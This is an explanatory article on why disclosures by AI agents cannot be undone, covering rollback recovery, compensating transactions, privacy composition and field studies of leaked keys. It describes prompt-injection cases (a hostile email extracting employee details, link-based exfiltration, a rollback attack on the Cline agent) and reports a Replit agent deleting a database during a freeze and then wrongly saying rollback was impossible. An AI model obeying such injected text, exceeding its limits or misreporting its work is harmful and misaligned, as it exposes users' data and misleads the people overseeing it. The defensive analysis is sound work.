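# Why Information Disclosed by AI Agents Cannot Be Recalled

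## What counts as an irreversible disclosure

An irreversible disclosure is a release of information that nobody can take back. People make them when they put a letter in the wrong envelope or talk too freely, and AI agents that act on a user's behalf now make them too. An agent can send email, publish posts, share files and open web pages, often with no one watching each step, and any of these acts can reveal information to someone who did not have it. Whether the agent's owner can repair the mistake depends on what leaked, who received it and what the owner means by repair.

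### Agents, tool calls and disclosure

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, working in a loop. According to *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy research (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), the model reasons about a goal, chooses an action, observes the outcome and repeats these steps until it finishes the task. The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names an operation, such as sending an email, and supplies the values the operation needs, such as the address, subject line and body. Ordinary software around the model reads the request and carries it out.

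Information gets out through those values, which programmers call arguments. The model fills them in from anything available to it, including the user's request, earlier messages, files it has opened, and the results of previous calls. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Claws in Plain Sight* that permission to see data does not include permission to send it somewhere. Conventional tool permissions control whether an agent may use the email tool, but not which facts it may put in a given email.

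Disclosure here means any act, intended or not, that puts information within reach of a party who did not have it. The definition does not require that anyone has read the information, because an owner can seldom prove that nobody has. The *HIPAA Administrative Simplification Regulation Text* (2013), the federal health-privacy rules from the US Department of Health and Human Services, likewise counts giving an outsider access to a record as disclosure, just as it counts handing the record over.

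Many disclosures are mistakes, but attackers cause others through prompt injection. They hide instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page or an incoming email, to make the agent act against its user. This works because the user's request and the attacker's instructions both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which has authority. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection; in the direct form, the attacker types the instructions into the model's input. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) includes a real example from 2025, an email that looks like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. Partway down, it asks for an employee's name and address from the mailbox and says that the reader's AI assistant has full authorisation to submit them to a "compliance validation system". When testers asked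 ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new-employee process, the attack worked half the time.

OpenAI explains that an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong setting, such as sending information out.

### The ways out

Email is the most familiar example of an irreversible disclosure. Once a message reaches the recipient's mail server, the sender no longer controls it, and the recipient can save, print or forward it. *Data Confidentiality* (Fisher, Craft and colleagues, 2024), a guide to data breaches from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a scenario in which an employee accidentally copies the wrong colleague into an email with a confidential attachment. The colleague has a grievance against the company and saves the files at once. An AI agent that picks an address from a contact list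 can make the same mistake.

An agent that posts publicly cannot list everyone who sees the post. It can delete the post a minute later, but the people who read it may still know what it said. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) make this point at the start of *Can You Undo It?*, their study of which agent actions can be reversed.

When an agent shares a link, it makes a file available instead of sending it, and anyone with the address can open the file or pass the address on. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how people created links to show chatbot conversations to someone they knew, and others could find those links through search engines. Deleting a chat from their ChatGPT history did not remove the link. OpenAI later let users choose whether search engines could show their chats.

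Text that an agent pastes into an outside tool is easier to overlook. When the agent puts a paragraph into a translation service or an error message into another company's support form, the work feels internal, but the text is now on someone else's machine. Lahjouji and Colaco note that calls to such tools often carry sensitive data the agent has combined from several other sources. The user may see only the finished translation.

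A code repository stores a program together with its earlier versions. An agent that saves its work there may include a settings file with a password in it. Removing the password from the next version leaves it in the previous one. Everyone who has made a full copy of the repository also has its history, and if the repository is public, anyone could have made a copy.

The least obvious channel is the web request. To open a page, the browser has to send the site the address it wants, and that address can contain private information. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes an attack in which hostile text persuades the agent to open an address on the attacker's site with a private detail, such as the user's email address, added to the end. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, so the attacker can read the detail in the log. The user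 may not notice, because the request can happen in the background when the agent loads an image or previews a link. (OpenAI now checks addresses before its agents open them automatically.) A web request can also disclose information without an attacker. For example, an agent that searches the web for the tax treatment of a merger between two named firms has disclosed the merger to whoever runs the search engine.

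Waghmare and Sufi examined recorded test attacks on agents and could tie 29 successful ones to a particular action. A rule that separated reads from writes flagged 18 of those actions. Flagging the other 11 required treating a web visit as a possible leak.

Agents also write notes to long-term memory and pass messages to other agents. Either can carry data across a trust boundary, which separates the people and systems cleared to hold that data from all others.

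### Four things "undo" could mean

If an agent sends something it should not have, undoing that could mean getting every copy back, ending further access, making the information useless, or removing the recipient's knowledge of it. A remedy that achieves one of these may do nothing towards the others.

Recall, in the strict sense, means getting back or destroying every copy. Fisher and colleagues write that once digital data is in unauthorised hands, no method can guarantee this, partly because the owner cannot search other people's machines for copies. A cooperative recipient can reduce the risk. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), considers a company that mistakenly sends personal data to a supplier it often uses. The company can ask the supplier to return the data or destroy it securely, and if it knows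 the supplier well enough to trust the answer, the remaining risk may be so low that it need not notify anyone. The EDPB still counts the event as a breach, and the company has a credible promise rather than proof that every copy was returned or destroyed.

Ending further access is more feasible. A site can take down a post, an owner can disable a link, and an administrator can delete a message from colleagues' mailboxes. In the NIST email scenario, the organisation may be able to remove the attachment automatically from its own network, but not from another company's. Fisher and colleagues also describe wiping a lost laptop remotely, which works only if the laptop tries to reconnect. Such measures can prevent new people from seeing the information, but they don't remove copies that others have already saved. Their effectiveness therefore depends heavily on the exposure window, the time between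 the disclosure and when a remedy takes effect.

Some information can be made useless even though copies of it remain. Key rotation does this for a leaked password or access key. The owner cancels the old one and issues a new one, so the copies no longer give access to anything. Encryption has a similar effect if the owner encrypted the data before it leaked and the key did not leak with it. The EDPB accepts that suitably encrypted data is unintelligible to anyone without the key, but it does not accept this of data in which names have only been replaced with codes. Most information has neither protection. A diagnosis, for example, cannot be cancelled and reissued as a password can.

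No technical measure can remove what the recipient has learned. Vanlightly's *Remediation*, a 2025 essay on what to do after agents go wrong, gives the example of an email sent to the wrong person, who cannot unread it. The usual response is a compensating action, a later act that offsets the earlier one without undoing it. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that users can interrupt and redirect, gives the example of sending a follow-up correction to compensate for an email. A correction makes sense if the email was false, but if it was true and confidential, there is nothing to correct, and a second message may only draw attention to the first.

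### Why a backup does not help

Leaking data differs from destroying it, because destroyed data can be restored if a copy survives. Vanlightly recounts two cases of destruction from July 2025. In one, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a user's production database during a freeze on changes, then told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data. In the other, Google's Gemini CLI agent issued a command to create a folder, did not detect that the command had failed, and moved a user's files into the nonexistent folder. The files were lost, but a copy kept elsewhere would have restored them.

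When an agent discloses data, the harm is that someone else now has it. Restoring a backup, which would repair a deletion, does not help because the owner still has the data.

NIST's earlier guides could define recovery from data alteration as rolling the data back to a time before the alteration. Fisher and colleagues found no such process for a loss of confidentiality. The organisation could only use non-technical measures to reduce the financial and reputational damage, and learn lessons for next time. In European guidance, the EDPB similarly distinguishes an availability breach, in which an organisation loses access to personal data or destroys it, from a confidentiality breach, in which the data reaches someone it should not. It treats a deletion as a permanent loss of availability if the organisation cannot restore the data, for example from a backup. Restoring a backup after a confidentiality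 breach would not take the data back from whoever received it.

A single incident can cause both reversible and irreversible harm. If criminals copy a company's files and then encrypt the originals for ransom, a good backup gets the company working again, but the criminals still have the copies. Fisher and colleagues state that, in their own ransomware scenario, their design has no technical means of recovering the stolen data.

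Deletion can be irreversible too if no backup exists, but the owner can prevent this by keeping backups on machines they control. Deletion is also easier to notice than copying, because a database looks the same after someone copies it.

### A diagnostic file with three secrets in it

In a hypothetical case, a company's billing software keeps crashing, and an employee asks an agent to send the vendor a diagnostic file. The agent collects recent logs and settings and emails them. The settings include an access key to the company's customer database. One log entry quotes a customer's message explaining that a payment was late because of treatment for a serious illness. The file also contains a notice telling engineers not to change any systems before a certain date because the company will announce a merger that day. No attacker was involved, and the vendor needed only the crash records.

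The company can cancel the key within minutes of noticing the disclosure, and the vendor's copy then no longer works. But if someone has already used the key to download customer records, that is a second disclosure, and issuing a new key does not undo it.

The medical note contains nothing that can be cancelled. The customer cannot get a different medical history, so the note stays sensitive for life. According to HHS's *Health Information of Deceased Individuals*, US federal rules protect a person's health records for 50 years after death. Those rules bind health-care providers, insurers and their contractors, and might not cover this company, but they suggest how long such a fact can matter to surviving relatives. The company should ask the vendor to destroy the file, but it would have only the vendor's word that the file was destroyed.

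The merger date is sensitive only until the merger is announced and the date becomes public. Before then, a person who knows it could trade on it or tip off a rival bidder. The company could shorten this period by announcing early, if the deal allows, but it could not take back profits that somebody has already made from knowing the date.

### Contextual integrity

None of the three items was completely secret. The customer's doctor knows about the illness, the database administrator holds the key, and the lawyers on both sides know the date. The email was harmful because of where it went. The standard account of this idea is contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, set out in 2004. On this view, privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits the setting, not on whether it is secret. Five elements describe a flow: the sender, the recipient,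 the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the terms on which people share it (in confidence, for instance, or because the law requires it). *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a paper on document retrieval, summarises the test as requiring all five to fit the norms of the setting. Du and colleagues give an example of how much the recipient can matter. An assistant is drafting an email and includes the sentence "John is talking to a few companies about switching jobs". If the email is to a recruiter whom John has asked for help, the sentence is proper and useful. If it is to John's current manager, John could lose a promotion or his job.

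The EDPB gives a more serious example. Disclosing an adoptive parent's name and address to most people would do little damage, but disclosing them to a birth parent could have very severe consequences for the adoptive parent and the child.

A filter that searches outgoing text for sensitive words cannot distinguish an email to the recruiter from one to the manager, because the words are the same. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that people who try to apply contextual integrity often reduce it to blocking a fixed list of sensitive items, partly because social norms are hard to define. Before sending anything, an agent has to judge who the recipient is and what the sharing is for. The recruiter's knowledge of John's plans is as permanent as the manager's would be, but John has no reason to want it recalled.

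## Theory: why a sent message cannot be rolled back

By the 1980s, computer scientists had worked out how a program could recover from a crash and continue almost as if nothing had happened. The method could roll back nearly everything except what the program had already sent to the outside world. The same method and limit now apply to AI agents.

### The output commit problem

In rollback recovery, a running program saves a copy of its state at intervals. Each copy is called a checkpoint. After a crash, the program restarts from a checkpoint and loses only the work done since then.

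Recovery is harder when several programs exchange messages. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes a program that sends a message, crashes and returns to a checkpoint from before it sent the message. The receiver now holds a message that the sender has no record of sending. No correct run could produce that situation, so the receiver must also return to a point before the message arrived. That may force a third program to roll back, and in the worst case every program returns to its starting point.

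A system can undo a message between its own programs if it rolls back both the sender and the receiver, but it cannot undo a message to the outside world. The survey's examples are a printer, which cannot unprint a character, and a cash machine, which cannot recover the money it has given a customer. The survey models the outside world as a process that receives messages but cannot roll back or take part in recovery.

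Because the receiver cannot roll back, the sender must never have to roll back to a point before it sent the message. Before releasing any output, the system must therefore ensure that it can recover the state that produced that output after any later failure. This is the output commit problem, a term that Elnozahy and colleagues credit to Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini's 1985 work.

The usual solution is to hold the output temporarily. A patent on this approach, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, gives an example with two programs and a printer. The second program has a line to print that depends on a message from the first program, which in turn depends on an input that the first program has not yet saved to permanent storage. If the line were printed and the first program then crashed before saving the input, the input would be lost and the recovered system would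 have no basis for the printed result. The system therefore tracks which inputs each output depends on and releases the line only after saving all of them, which delays printing.

The patent allows one exception. If the receiver is a database that can process a message provisionally, the system may send the message early and later tell the database to keep or discard the result. Recall works here because the receiver was built to discard messages on request. Another company's mail server has no such mechanism, and the person reading the email has not agreed to discard it on request.

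Output commit stops a system from losing track of what it sent, but it does not check whether the message should have been sent. An agent could save all its work properly, email a medical file to the wrong person and still satisfy the rule. The interval between writing a message and releasing it is useful for agents because it leaves time for such a check. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) uses this interval to hold an agent's outgoing actions until a check approves them.

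### An email and a checkpoint

Many agent frameworks, the software that runs an agent's loop, now save checkpoints so a user can rewind the agent after an error. Suppose an employee asks an agent to email an insurer the dates of a colleague's sick leave.

1. The agent reads the leave record, and the framework saves a checkpoint. In the saved state, the email is still to be done.
2. The agent writes the email and sends it. The insurer's mail server accepts it.
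3. The agent crashes before the framework saves another checkpoint.
4. The framework restores the earlier checkpoint. The email is again on the agent's list of things to do, although the insurer already has it.
5. The agent writes the email again and sends it.

The problem starts at step 4. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) describes it with a simple model. If the checkpoint dates from 10:00 and the rollback happens at 10:05, the agent resumes with its own state from 10:00, but the outside world is still in its 10:05 state. An agent that ran without interruption could never be in that position.

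The second email may also differ from the first. Older recovery systems assumed that software could record every unpredictable event and feed it back in the original order, so that the program would run exactly as before. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even with the randomness turned off, tiny rounding differences in the chips that run the model can change its output. If the first email gave only the dates of the leave and the second added the reason for it, the recovery would have disclosed more to the insurer than the first email did.

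Payment services often guard against accidental repeats by ignoring a second request with the same reference number. Zheng and colleagues tested whether this protects agents, using a simulated bank among other services. After each crash, the restored agent created a new reference number, so the bank treated the repeat as a new transfer. The agent duplicated the action in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The experiment was small, but the comparison points clearly to the restore as the cause. Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed an outside action would happen exactly once. Users of one of them, CrewAI, had reported that it resent emails.

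Saving the record before sending the message does not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues built 31 workflows that send messages and caused a failure between the two steps. When the agent sent first, recovery went wrong in 29 workflows, typically by repeating a message. When it saved first, recovery went wrong in 30, because the record showed a message that the agent had never sent. These rates describe a failure at the worst possible moment. In 1,735 runs of more ordinary tasks, outside effects were forgotten in only 2.3%, though few of those tasks involved outside services. Replay after a rollback changed the result in a way that mattered to the task in 67.7%.

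A rollback can also cause a disclosure that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose an agent saves a list of current employees who should receive sensitive documents, and one of them leaves. A rollback restores the old list, and the agent sends the next document to a former employee. Wu and colleagues also demonstrated an attack on Cline, a coding agent, which was setting up email forwarding on a test mailbox. The agent created the forwarding rule correctly and then switched to the real mailbox to inspect it. A hostile service made the agent fail at that point, and the user rolled it back. The mail service did not roll back and still had the real mailbox selected, so when the agent created the rule again, the rule forwarded mail from the real mailbox.

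Better records can prevent the second email. The system in *AgentRewind* (2026) logs each response from the model and each result from a tool. When it rewinds the agent to a checkpoint, it reads the steps before that point from the log instead of running them again, so emails sent in those steps do not go out twice. Everything after the checkpoint runs live. Zheng and colleagues propose that a second model compare each new action with a log of irreversible ones and block repeats, but they have not built this.

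Neither design affects the first email. Similarly, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that deleting part of an agent's conversation doesn't reverse a change to a file or a request sent over the network. A checkpoint of the computer can restore the file.

### Real actions and compensating actions

Database designers faced the same limit. They group related changes into a transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. For example, when a bank moves money between two accounts, it must not subtract the money from one without adding it to the other. The database keeps a log of old values so that it can restore them if it has to cancel a half-finished transaction.

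Some actions have no old value to restore. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, divided actions into three classes. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need not be undone. Protected actions, such as changing a database record, can and must be undone if the transaction fails. Real actions cannot be undone, and Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and aeroplane wings. Gray illustrated the difference with the Greek myth of Theseus, who unwound a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth and could follow it back out after killing the Minotaur, but could not bring the Minotaur back to life.

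Gray counted ordinary message operations as protected, which makes sense while a message stays inside a system that can cancel it. An email to another company has left any such system, so it is a real action, like dispensing cash. Under Gray's rule, the system records the real action it intends to take, finishes everything that might still fail, and only then performs the action. It also numbers each action so that it can discard duplicates after a crash.

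Waiting until the end is not always possible, because some tasks need outside actions along the way. A travel agent has to book flights, cars and hotels with separate companies before the customer has a complete trip. If the customer cancels, the travel agent cannot erase those bookings from the companies' histories and must ask each company to cancel. Gray called this kind of later transaction a compensating transaction. In Gray's proposal, each step leaves a record of how to compensate for it, and if all else fails, the compensation may be a message asking a human for help. Accountants similarly leave a wrong entry in the books and add a new one to correct it.

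*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) developed this into a general method for long tasks. A saga is a long transaction split into smaller ones, each of which finishes separately and has a compensating transaction. If the third transaction fails, the system compensates for the second and then the first. This keeps a long task from tying up the database for hours, but it is a problem for confidential information because other people and programs can see the result of the first transaction before the system compensates for it.

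Suppose an agent books a meeting room, adds the meeting to a shared calendar and emails an invitation that names a secret project. If the meeting falls through, the agent can release the room, making it as available as before. It can also delete the calendar entry, although a colleague may have seen it. It can compensate for the invitation by sending a cancellation, but this leaves the recipient with two emails about the project instead of none. The cancellation is worth sending because it may stop the recipient from turning up, but the recipient still has the project's name.

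A correction notice likewise adds a second message without removing the first. If the first email gave the wrong delivery address, a prompt correction can prevent all of the harm, but it doesn't help if the email disclosed true, confidential information. The University of Washington's *Compensating Transactions*, a set of lecture slides, advises designers to provide a compensation for every type of transaction but warns that some compensations are incomplete, and gives firing a missile as an example.

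### The arithmetic of copies

The chance that everyone who received a leaked document will delete it falls quickly as the number of recipients grows.

Suppose each holder deletes every copy they have with probability 0.95, which is generous. With one holder, the chance that the document disappears is 0.95. With 20 holders, all 20 must delete it, and the chance is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

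0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

At least one copy is therefore more likely than not to survive. If each of 100 holders has a 95% chance of deleting the document, the chance that every copy disappears is 0.95^100, or about 0.006. On average, five holders would still have it. For a 95% chance of removing every copy, each holder would need to delete with a probability of about 99.95%.

This calculation assumes that the holders act independently, meaning that one holder deleting the document makes it no more or less likely that another does. That is often false. If all 20 work for the same company, an administrator might delete the document from every mailbox at once. If that worked 95% of the time, the chance of removing every copy would be 0.95 instead of 0.36. Dependence can also lower the chance. If exactly one of the 20 always kept a copy, and each was equally likely to be that one, each would still delete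 with probability 0.95, but the chance of removing every copy would be zero.

The figure of 0.95 is illustrative, and field studies of copied data give a better idea of how often copies survive. The calculation also leaves out people the owner doesn't know about. A recipient may forward the document, then delete their own copy and truthfully confirm that they have done so.

Deleting a message does not change what its recipients know. Deletion can reduce the number of copies, but the group of people who have ever had access to the information can only stay the same or grow.

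### How separate releases add up

An agent that works for months makes many small disclosures, and someone who collects them can learn more than any one of them reveals.

Differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what published statistics reveal about any one person, makes this accumulation measurable. The publisher adds random noise to each result so that including or leaving out one person's record changes the probability of any given result by a factor of at most e^ε. Here e is about 2.718, and a smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy.

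With an epsilon of 0.5, the factor is about 1.65. Suppose an observer knows everyone else's record and thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular person's record is in the data. After seeing the result, the observer can be at most about 62% sure either way. Now suppose the publisher makes ten such releases from the same data. Under a rule called sequential composition, the epsilons add:

10 × 0.5 = 5

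The factor is now e^5, or about 148, and the observer could be more than 99% sure. This is an upper limit, and the observer may learn much less. More refined methods can give a lower total if the publisher accepts a small chance that the limit fails. But no release has a negative epsilon, so a later one cannot bring the sum down. Taking the earlier results off a website doesn't reduce it either, because the observer may have saved them. The publisher can only withhold the next release, so publishers often set a total in advance, called a privacy budget.

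These releases are unusually careful. An agent that states a fact about someone in an email adds no noise, so differential privacy puts no finite limit on what that email reveals.

Releases can also combine to disclose information that nobody would notice by reading them one at a time. Suppose an agent tells a consultant in March that the six people on a team earn £61,000 on average. In April a seventh person joins, and the agent reports that the average is now £63,000. Neither message gives anyone's salary. Six people at £61,000 make £366,000, and seven at £63,000 make £441,000. If nobody else's pay has changed, the new person earns the difference, £75,000.

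The March email was harmless when the agent sent it, so a check at that time would have given no reason to stop it. A check in April could catch the problem only if it included the March email, which would be difficult if another agent had sent it. Once a consultant has done the subtraction, withdrawing either email does not make them forget the result.

The second release can also come from a stranger. In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency shared medical records of state employees, removing the names but leaving each patient's date of birth, sex and postcode. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge, which included the same three details and people's names. The state's governor, William Weld, was the only voter on the list with his combination of the three, so Sweeney could pick out his medical records. The agency did not control the voter list,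 and by then it could not recall the records it had shared.

### The value of waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that the chance of learning more is a reason to delay an action that cannot be undone, even for someone who is not averse to risk. This reason does not apply to actions that can be undone. Their example was building on wild land. A developer who waits can still build later, but one who builds now cannot restore the land if it turns out to have been worth more wild.

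The same reasoning applies to an email. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that it has the right recipient. Sending the email to the right person is worth 10 points, and sending it to the wrong one costs 100. If the agent sends it now, the expected value is:

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

This is positive, so an agent choosing only between sending the email and dropping it would send it. But suppose it can first ask the user, who always knows the right answer. It then sends the email only when the recipient is right, which raises the expected value by 5 points, to 0.95 × 10, or 9.5. The agent should ask unless the delay would lower the value by more than that. If the user catches only four out of five mistakes, asking still adds 4 points.

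Asking before sending an email is valuable only because the agent cannot recall the email completely and without any loss. Otherwise, it could send the email immediately, find out whether it had the right recipient, and recall the email if not.

The argument does not support checking every message. If the agent were 99.9% sure of the recipient, a perfect check would be worth only 0.1 points, and a busy user might reasonably prefer not to be interrupted. Waiting is also worthless if nobody learns anything in the meantime, as when a user approves every request without reading it. Some messages also have deadlines, and an agent that holds back a warning about a contaminated medicine may do harm as permanent as a disclosure. In Arrow and Fisher's example, the developer who waits can still build later, but a late warning may not prevent the harm.

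### Does it matter once the information is old?

One objection is that information loses its value over time. Next week's prices will be out of date in two weeks, and a secret merger eventually becomes public. If the information will soon be useless, it may not matter much that nobody can recall it.

Some of the harm from a leak does fade with time. A company that leaks a price list valid until Friday has much less to fear than one that leaks its customers' medical records. But the price list is still in the recipient's mailbox on Saturday. It is less useful by then, though the company did nothing to cause that unless it set new prices itself.

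Ageing also limits the harm least at the start, when the information is most useful. Suppose the harm a leak does each day falls by half every 10 days. Half of the total harm then happens in the first 10 days, and three quarters in the first 20. An owner who discovers the leak on day 20 can prevent at most a quarter of the total harm. If the information ages faster, the total harm is smaller, but the owner has less time to act.

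Not all information becomes less harmful with time. A date of birth never changes. An email about a product fault may have no commercial value after five years but still matter a great deal in court, because it shows when the company knew about the fault. The salary average in the March email became more revealing in April.

When an agent knows when confidential information will become public, it can sometimes wait until then to share it. For example, if an agent is about to email a supplier about a merger on Wednesday, and the companies will announce the merger on Friday, it can hold the email for two days so that it reveals only what the supplier could read in the news.

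## Field studies: where copies go and how long they last

People who disclose something by mistake usually delete the copy they can see. Researchers and journalists have looked for the other copies in mailboxes, code hosting sites, search engines, web archives and the training data of language models. People made most of the disclosures in these investigations, but an agent that sends the same email or publishes the same file leaves the same copies.

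### Email

Gmail shows an Undo button for a few seconds after a user presses Send. The default is five seconds, according to Levine's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (2023), a guide from Google. The University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail* explains that Gmail waits before sending the message, and pressing Undo during the wait cancels the send. Gmail cannot recall the message once it has been sent.

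Gmail's Undo Send delay helps people because they often notice a wrong address just after pressing Send. When an agent works overnight, nobody is at the screen, so the delay only makes the email arrive a few seconds later unless other software checks it in that time. The agent may not get the delay at all if it connects to Gmail through other software. The University of Alaska warns that people who read Gmail through another mail program may not have the Undo option.

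Outlook can recall sent messages in organisations that use Exchange Online, the mail service in Microsoft 365. The older version of this feature ran on the recipient's own computer and worked only if the recipient had Outlook for Windows open and had not yet read the message. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) puts the older version's success rate at between 40% and 50%. The new version deletes the message from the recipient's mailbox on Microsoft's servers, even if the recipient has read it or moved it to another folder. The copy on the recipient's phone or laptop disappears when the device next syncs.

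Microsoft reports a success rate of over 90% for the new version of its message recall, apparently based on several months of use by its own employees. A recall counts as successful if the service deletes the message, even if someone has already read it, so the figure does not show how often messages are deleted before anyone reads them.

Even a successful recall can leave copies. If the recipient or an inbox rule forwarded the message, the forwarded copy remains. If the organisation has placed the mailbox under a legal hold, which preserves its contents for a lawsuit or investigation, the organisation's lawyers can still find the recalled message.

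Until the summer of 2026, recall did not work outside the sender's organisation. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced that from mid-August an organisation could allow chosen outside organisations to recall messages they had sent to its staff. The feature is off by default, and a recall fails unless the recipient's administrators have turned it on and added the sender's organisation to a list. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) predicts that the feature will mainly help with confidential messages sent by mistake to trusted partners, but such partners could probably also have resolved the mistake by phone. A stranger who receives an email because of a mistyped address is unlikely to work for an organisation that has listed the sender's. An unprotected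 email to a Gmail or Proton address still cannot be recalled.

### Deleted code

In Git, the software behind most code repositories, each saved version is a commit. Git labels it with a hash, a long string of characters computed from the contents. On GitHub, the best-known site for hosting code, anyone can make a linked copy, or fork, of a public repository. GitHub stores a repository and its forks as one network, and users can open a commit from any of them through the others.

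*Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, by Joe Leon of Truffle Security, explains what this design does to deleted code. Truffle Security makes software for finding leaked passwords. Suppose a company publishes a repository and a stranger forks it. The company then commits a file with a password in it, notices, and deletes the whole repository. The stranger never updates the fork, so the password does not appear there. But GitHub keeps the company's commits in the network, and anyone who has the commit's hash can open the deleted file through the stranger's fork. Leon reported a case like this to a large technology company, which had deleted a repository containing the private key to an employee's GitHub account.

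Deleting a fork has the same weakness, because its commits stay reachable through the original repository. Leon's team found 40 working keys in deleted forks of three popular repositories belonging to a large AI company. The users had apparently forked the project, pasted their own key into an example file, done their work and deleted the fork.

Private code can get out this way too. A company might develop a tool in a private repository, fork it to build features it does not plan to publish, and later make the original public. Anyone can then reach, through the public repository, everything the company committed to the private fork before that day.

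Needing the hash gives little protection, because GitHub accepts a shortened hash, sometimes with as few as four characters. Each character has 16 possible values, so a program can try all 65,536 four-character combinations. GH Archive, an independent log of public activity on GitHub, also records the hashes of commits that developers later removed.

*How I Scanned all of GitHub's "Oops Commits" for Leaked Secrets* describes a search of the whole site using that log. When a developer removes the latest commit and forces GitHub to accept the shortened history, the log shows an update containing no new commits. Sharon Brizinov collected every such update since 2020, opened the removed commits, and tested the passwords and keys inside. Thousands still worked. One key gave administrator rights over every repository of Istio, a networking project used at Google, IBM and many other companies. The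 Istio team cancelled that key quickly. Working keys were more common in recent commits, most likely because older keys had expired or been cancelled by their owners. The removed commits last longer than the keys. Brizinov picked one from the log for January 2015, and GitHub still had it ten years later.

Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* reports that the hosting sites GitLab and Bitbucket, like GitHub, keep commits after a developer has rewritten the history to remove them.

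Such data can sometimes be removed, so Leon's description of it as available forever is slightly too strong. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository*, written for organisations that run their own GitHub server, explains how an administrator can purge a commit completely. The purge works only if no branch, fork or pull request (a proposal to merge changes) still refers to the commit, so the owner has to ask everyone with a fork to clean or delete it.

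GitHub cannot remove anything from clones, the full copies that people keep on their own computers. A colleague with an old clone can accidentally put the password back with their next update. Rewriting the history can also draw attention to the password, because someone with an old clone can compare it with the new version and see what the owner removed.

### Search caches and web crawls

A search engine saves copies of the pages it visits, and a copy can outlast the page. In *Wayback Copilot* (2025), the security company Lasso reports that one of its own private repositories had been public by mistake for a short time. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, saved the repository's pages then, and Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, could still give out their contents after Lasso made the repository private again.

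To measure how common this was, the researchers listed the repositories that had belonged to an organisation and been public at some point in 2024, checked which ones GitHub no longer showed, and searched Bing's cache for those. They recovered pages from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, including Google, IBM, PayPal and Microsoft itself. The pages contained more than 300 private keys, tokens and other secrets. The count includes any repository with at least one saved page, so the repositories may not have survived in full. Lasso did not report how many missing repositories it had looked up, so the chance that a briefly public repository ends up in a cache is unclear.

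Microsoft rated the problem as low severity but closed public access to the cache, though Copilot could still read it. In January 2025, after the change, Lasso's researchers asked Copilot about a repository that had disappeared from GitHub, and Copilot returned the code. The repository had held a tool for bypassing the safety controls on Microsoft's AI services, and Microsoft was suing the people behind the tool at the time.

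A search engine replaces its saved copy of a page when it next visits that page. Common Crawl, a non-profit, instead publishes dated snapshots of the web that anyone can download and keep, and AI companies use them as training data. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, scanned the December 2024 snapshot of 2.67 billion pages and found 11,908 keys and passwords that worked when tested on the services they belonged to.

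These keys appeared on 2.76 million pages, an average of about 230 pages each, though 37% of the keys appeared on only one page and a few appeared on thousands. The most repeated key, for a service that rates how walkable a neighbourhood is, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Its owner would have had to find and correct all of those pages to remove it from the live web, and the December snapshot would still contain it.

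### Shared chat links

A shared chatbot conversation has its own web page. If a search engine indexes that page, removing the conversation can take several steps, none of which causes the others. The search engine can drop the page from its results (delisting), the chatbot company can take the page down, and a web archive can remove its copy.

In the summer of 2025, shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results, and estimates of how many varied with the method of counting. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*, put the number at over 4,500, while 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reported on a researcher who had collected a far larger set. OpenAI withdrew the option that let search engines show shared chats and began removing conversations from Google's results.

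Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reports that a journalist and a Belgian researcher found 110,000 ChatGPT conversations in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, on the day that nearly 50,000 disappeared from Google. The archived conversations were complete and readable. In one, a user who claimed to be a lawyer for an energy group asked how to pay an indigenous community in the Amazon as little as possible for its land. In another, someone in an Arabic-speaking country asked for a story attacking their president, and the conversation contained enough detail to trace it to them.

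Many of these copies might have been removable. Mark Graham, the archive's director, told Digital Digging that OpenAI had not asked for the pages to be excluded and that the archive would probably have agreed if it had. The 110,000 conversations are therefore an example of an owner dealing with the search engine but forgetting the archive, not evidence that archives refuse removal requests.

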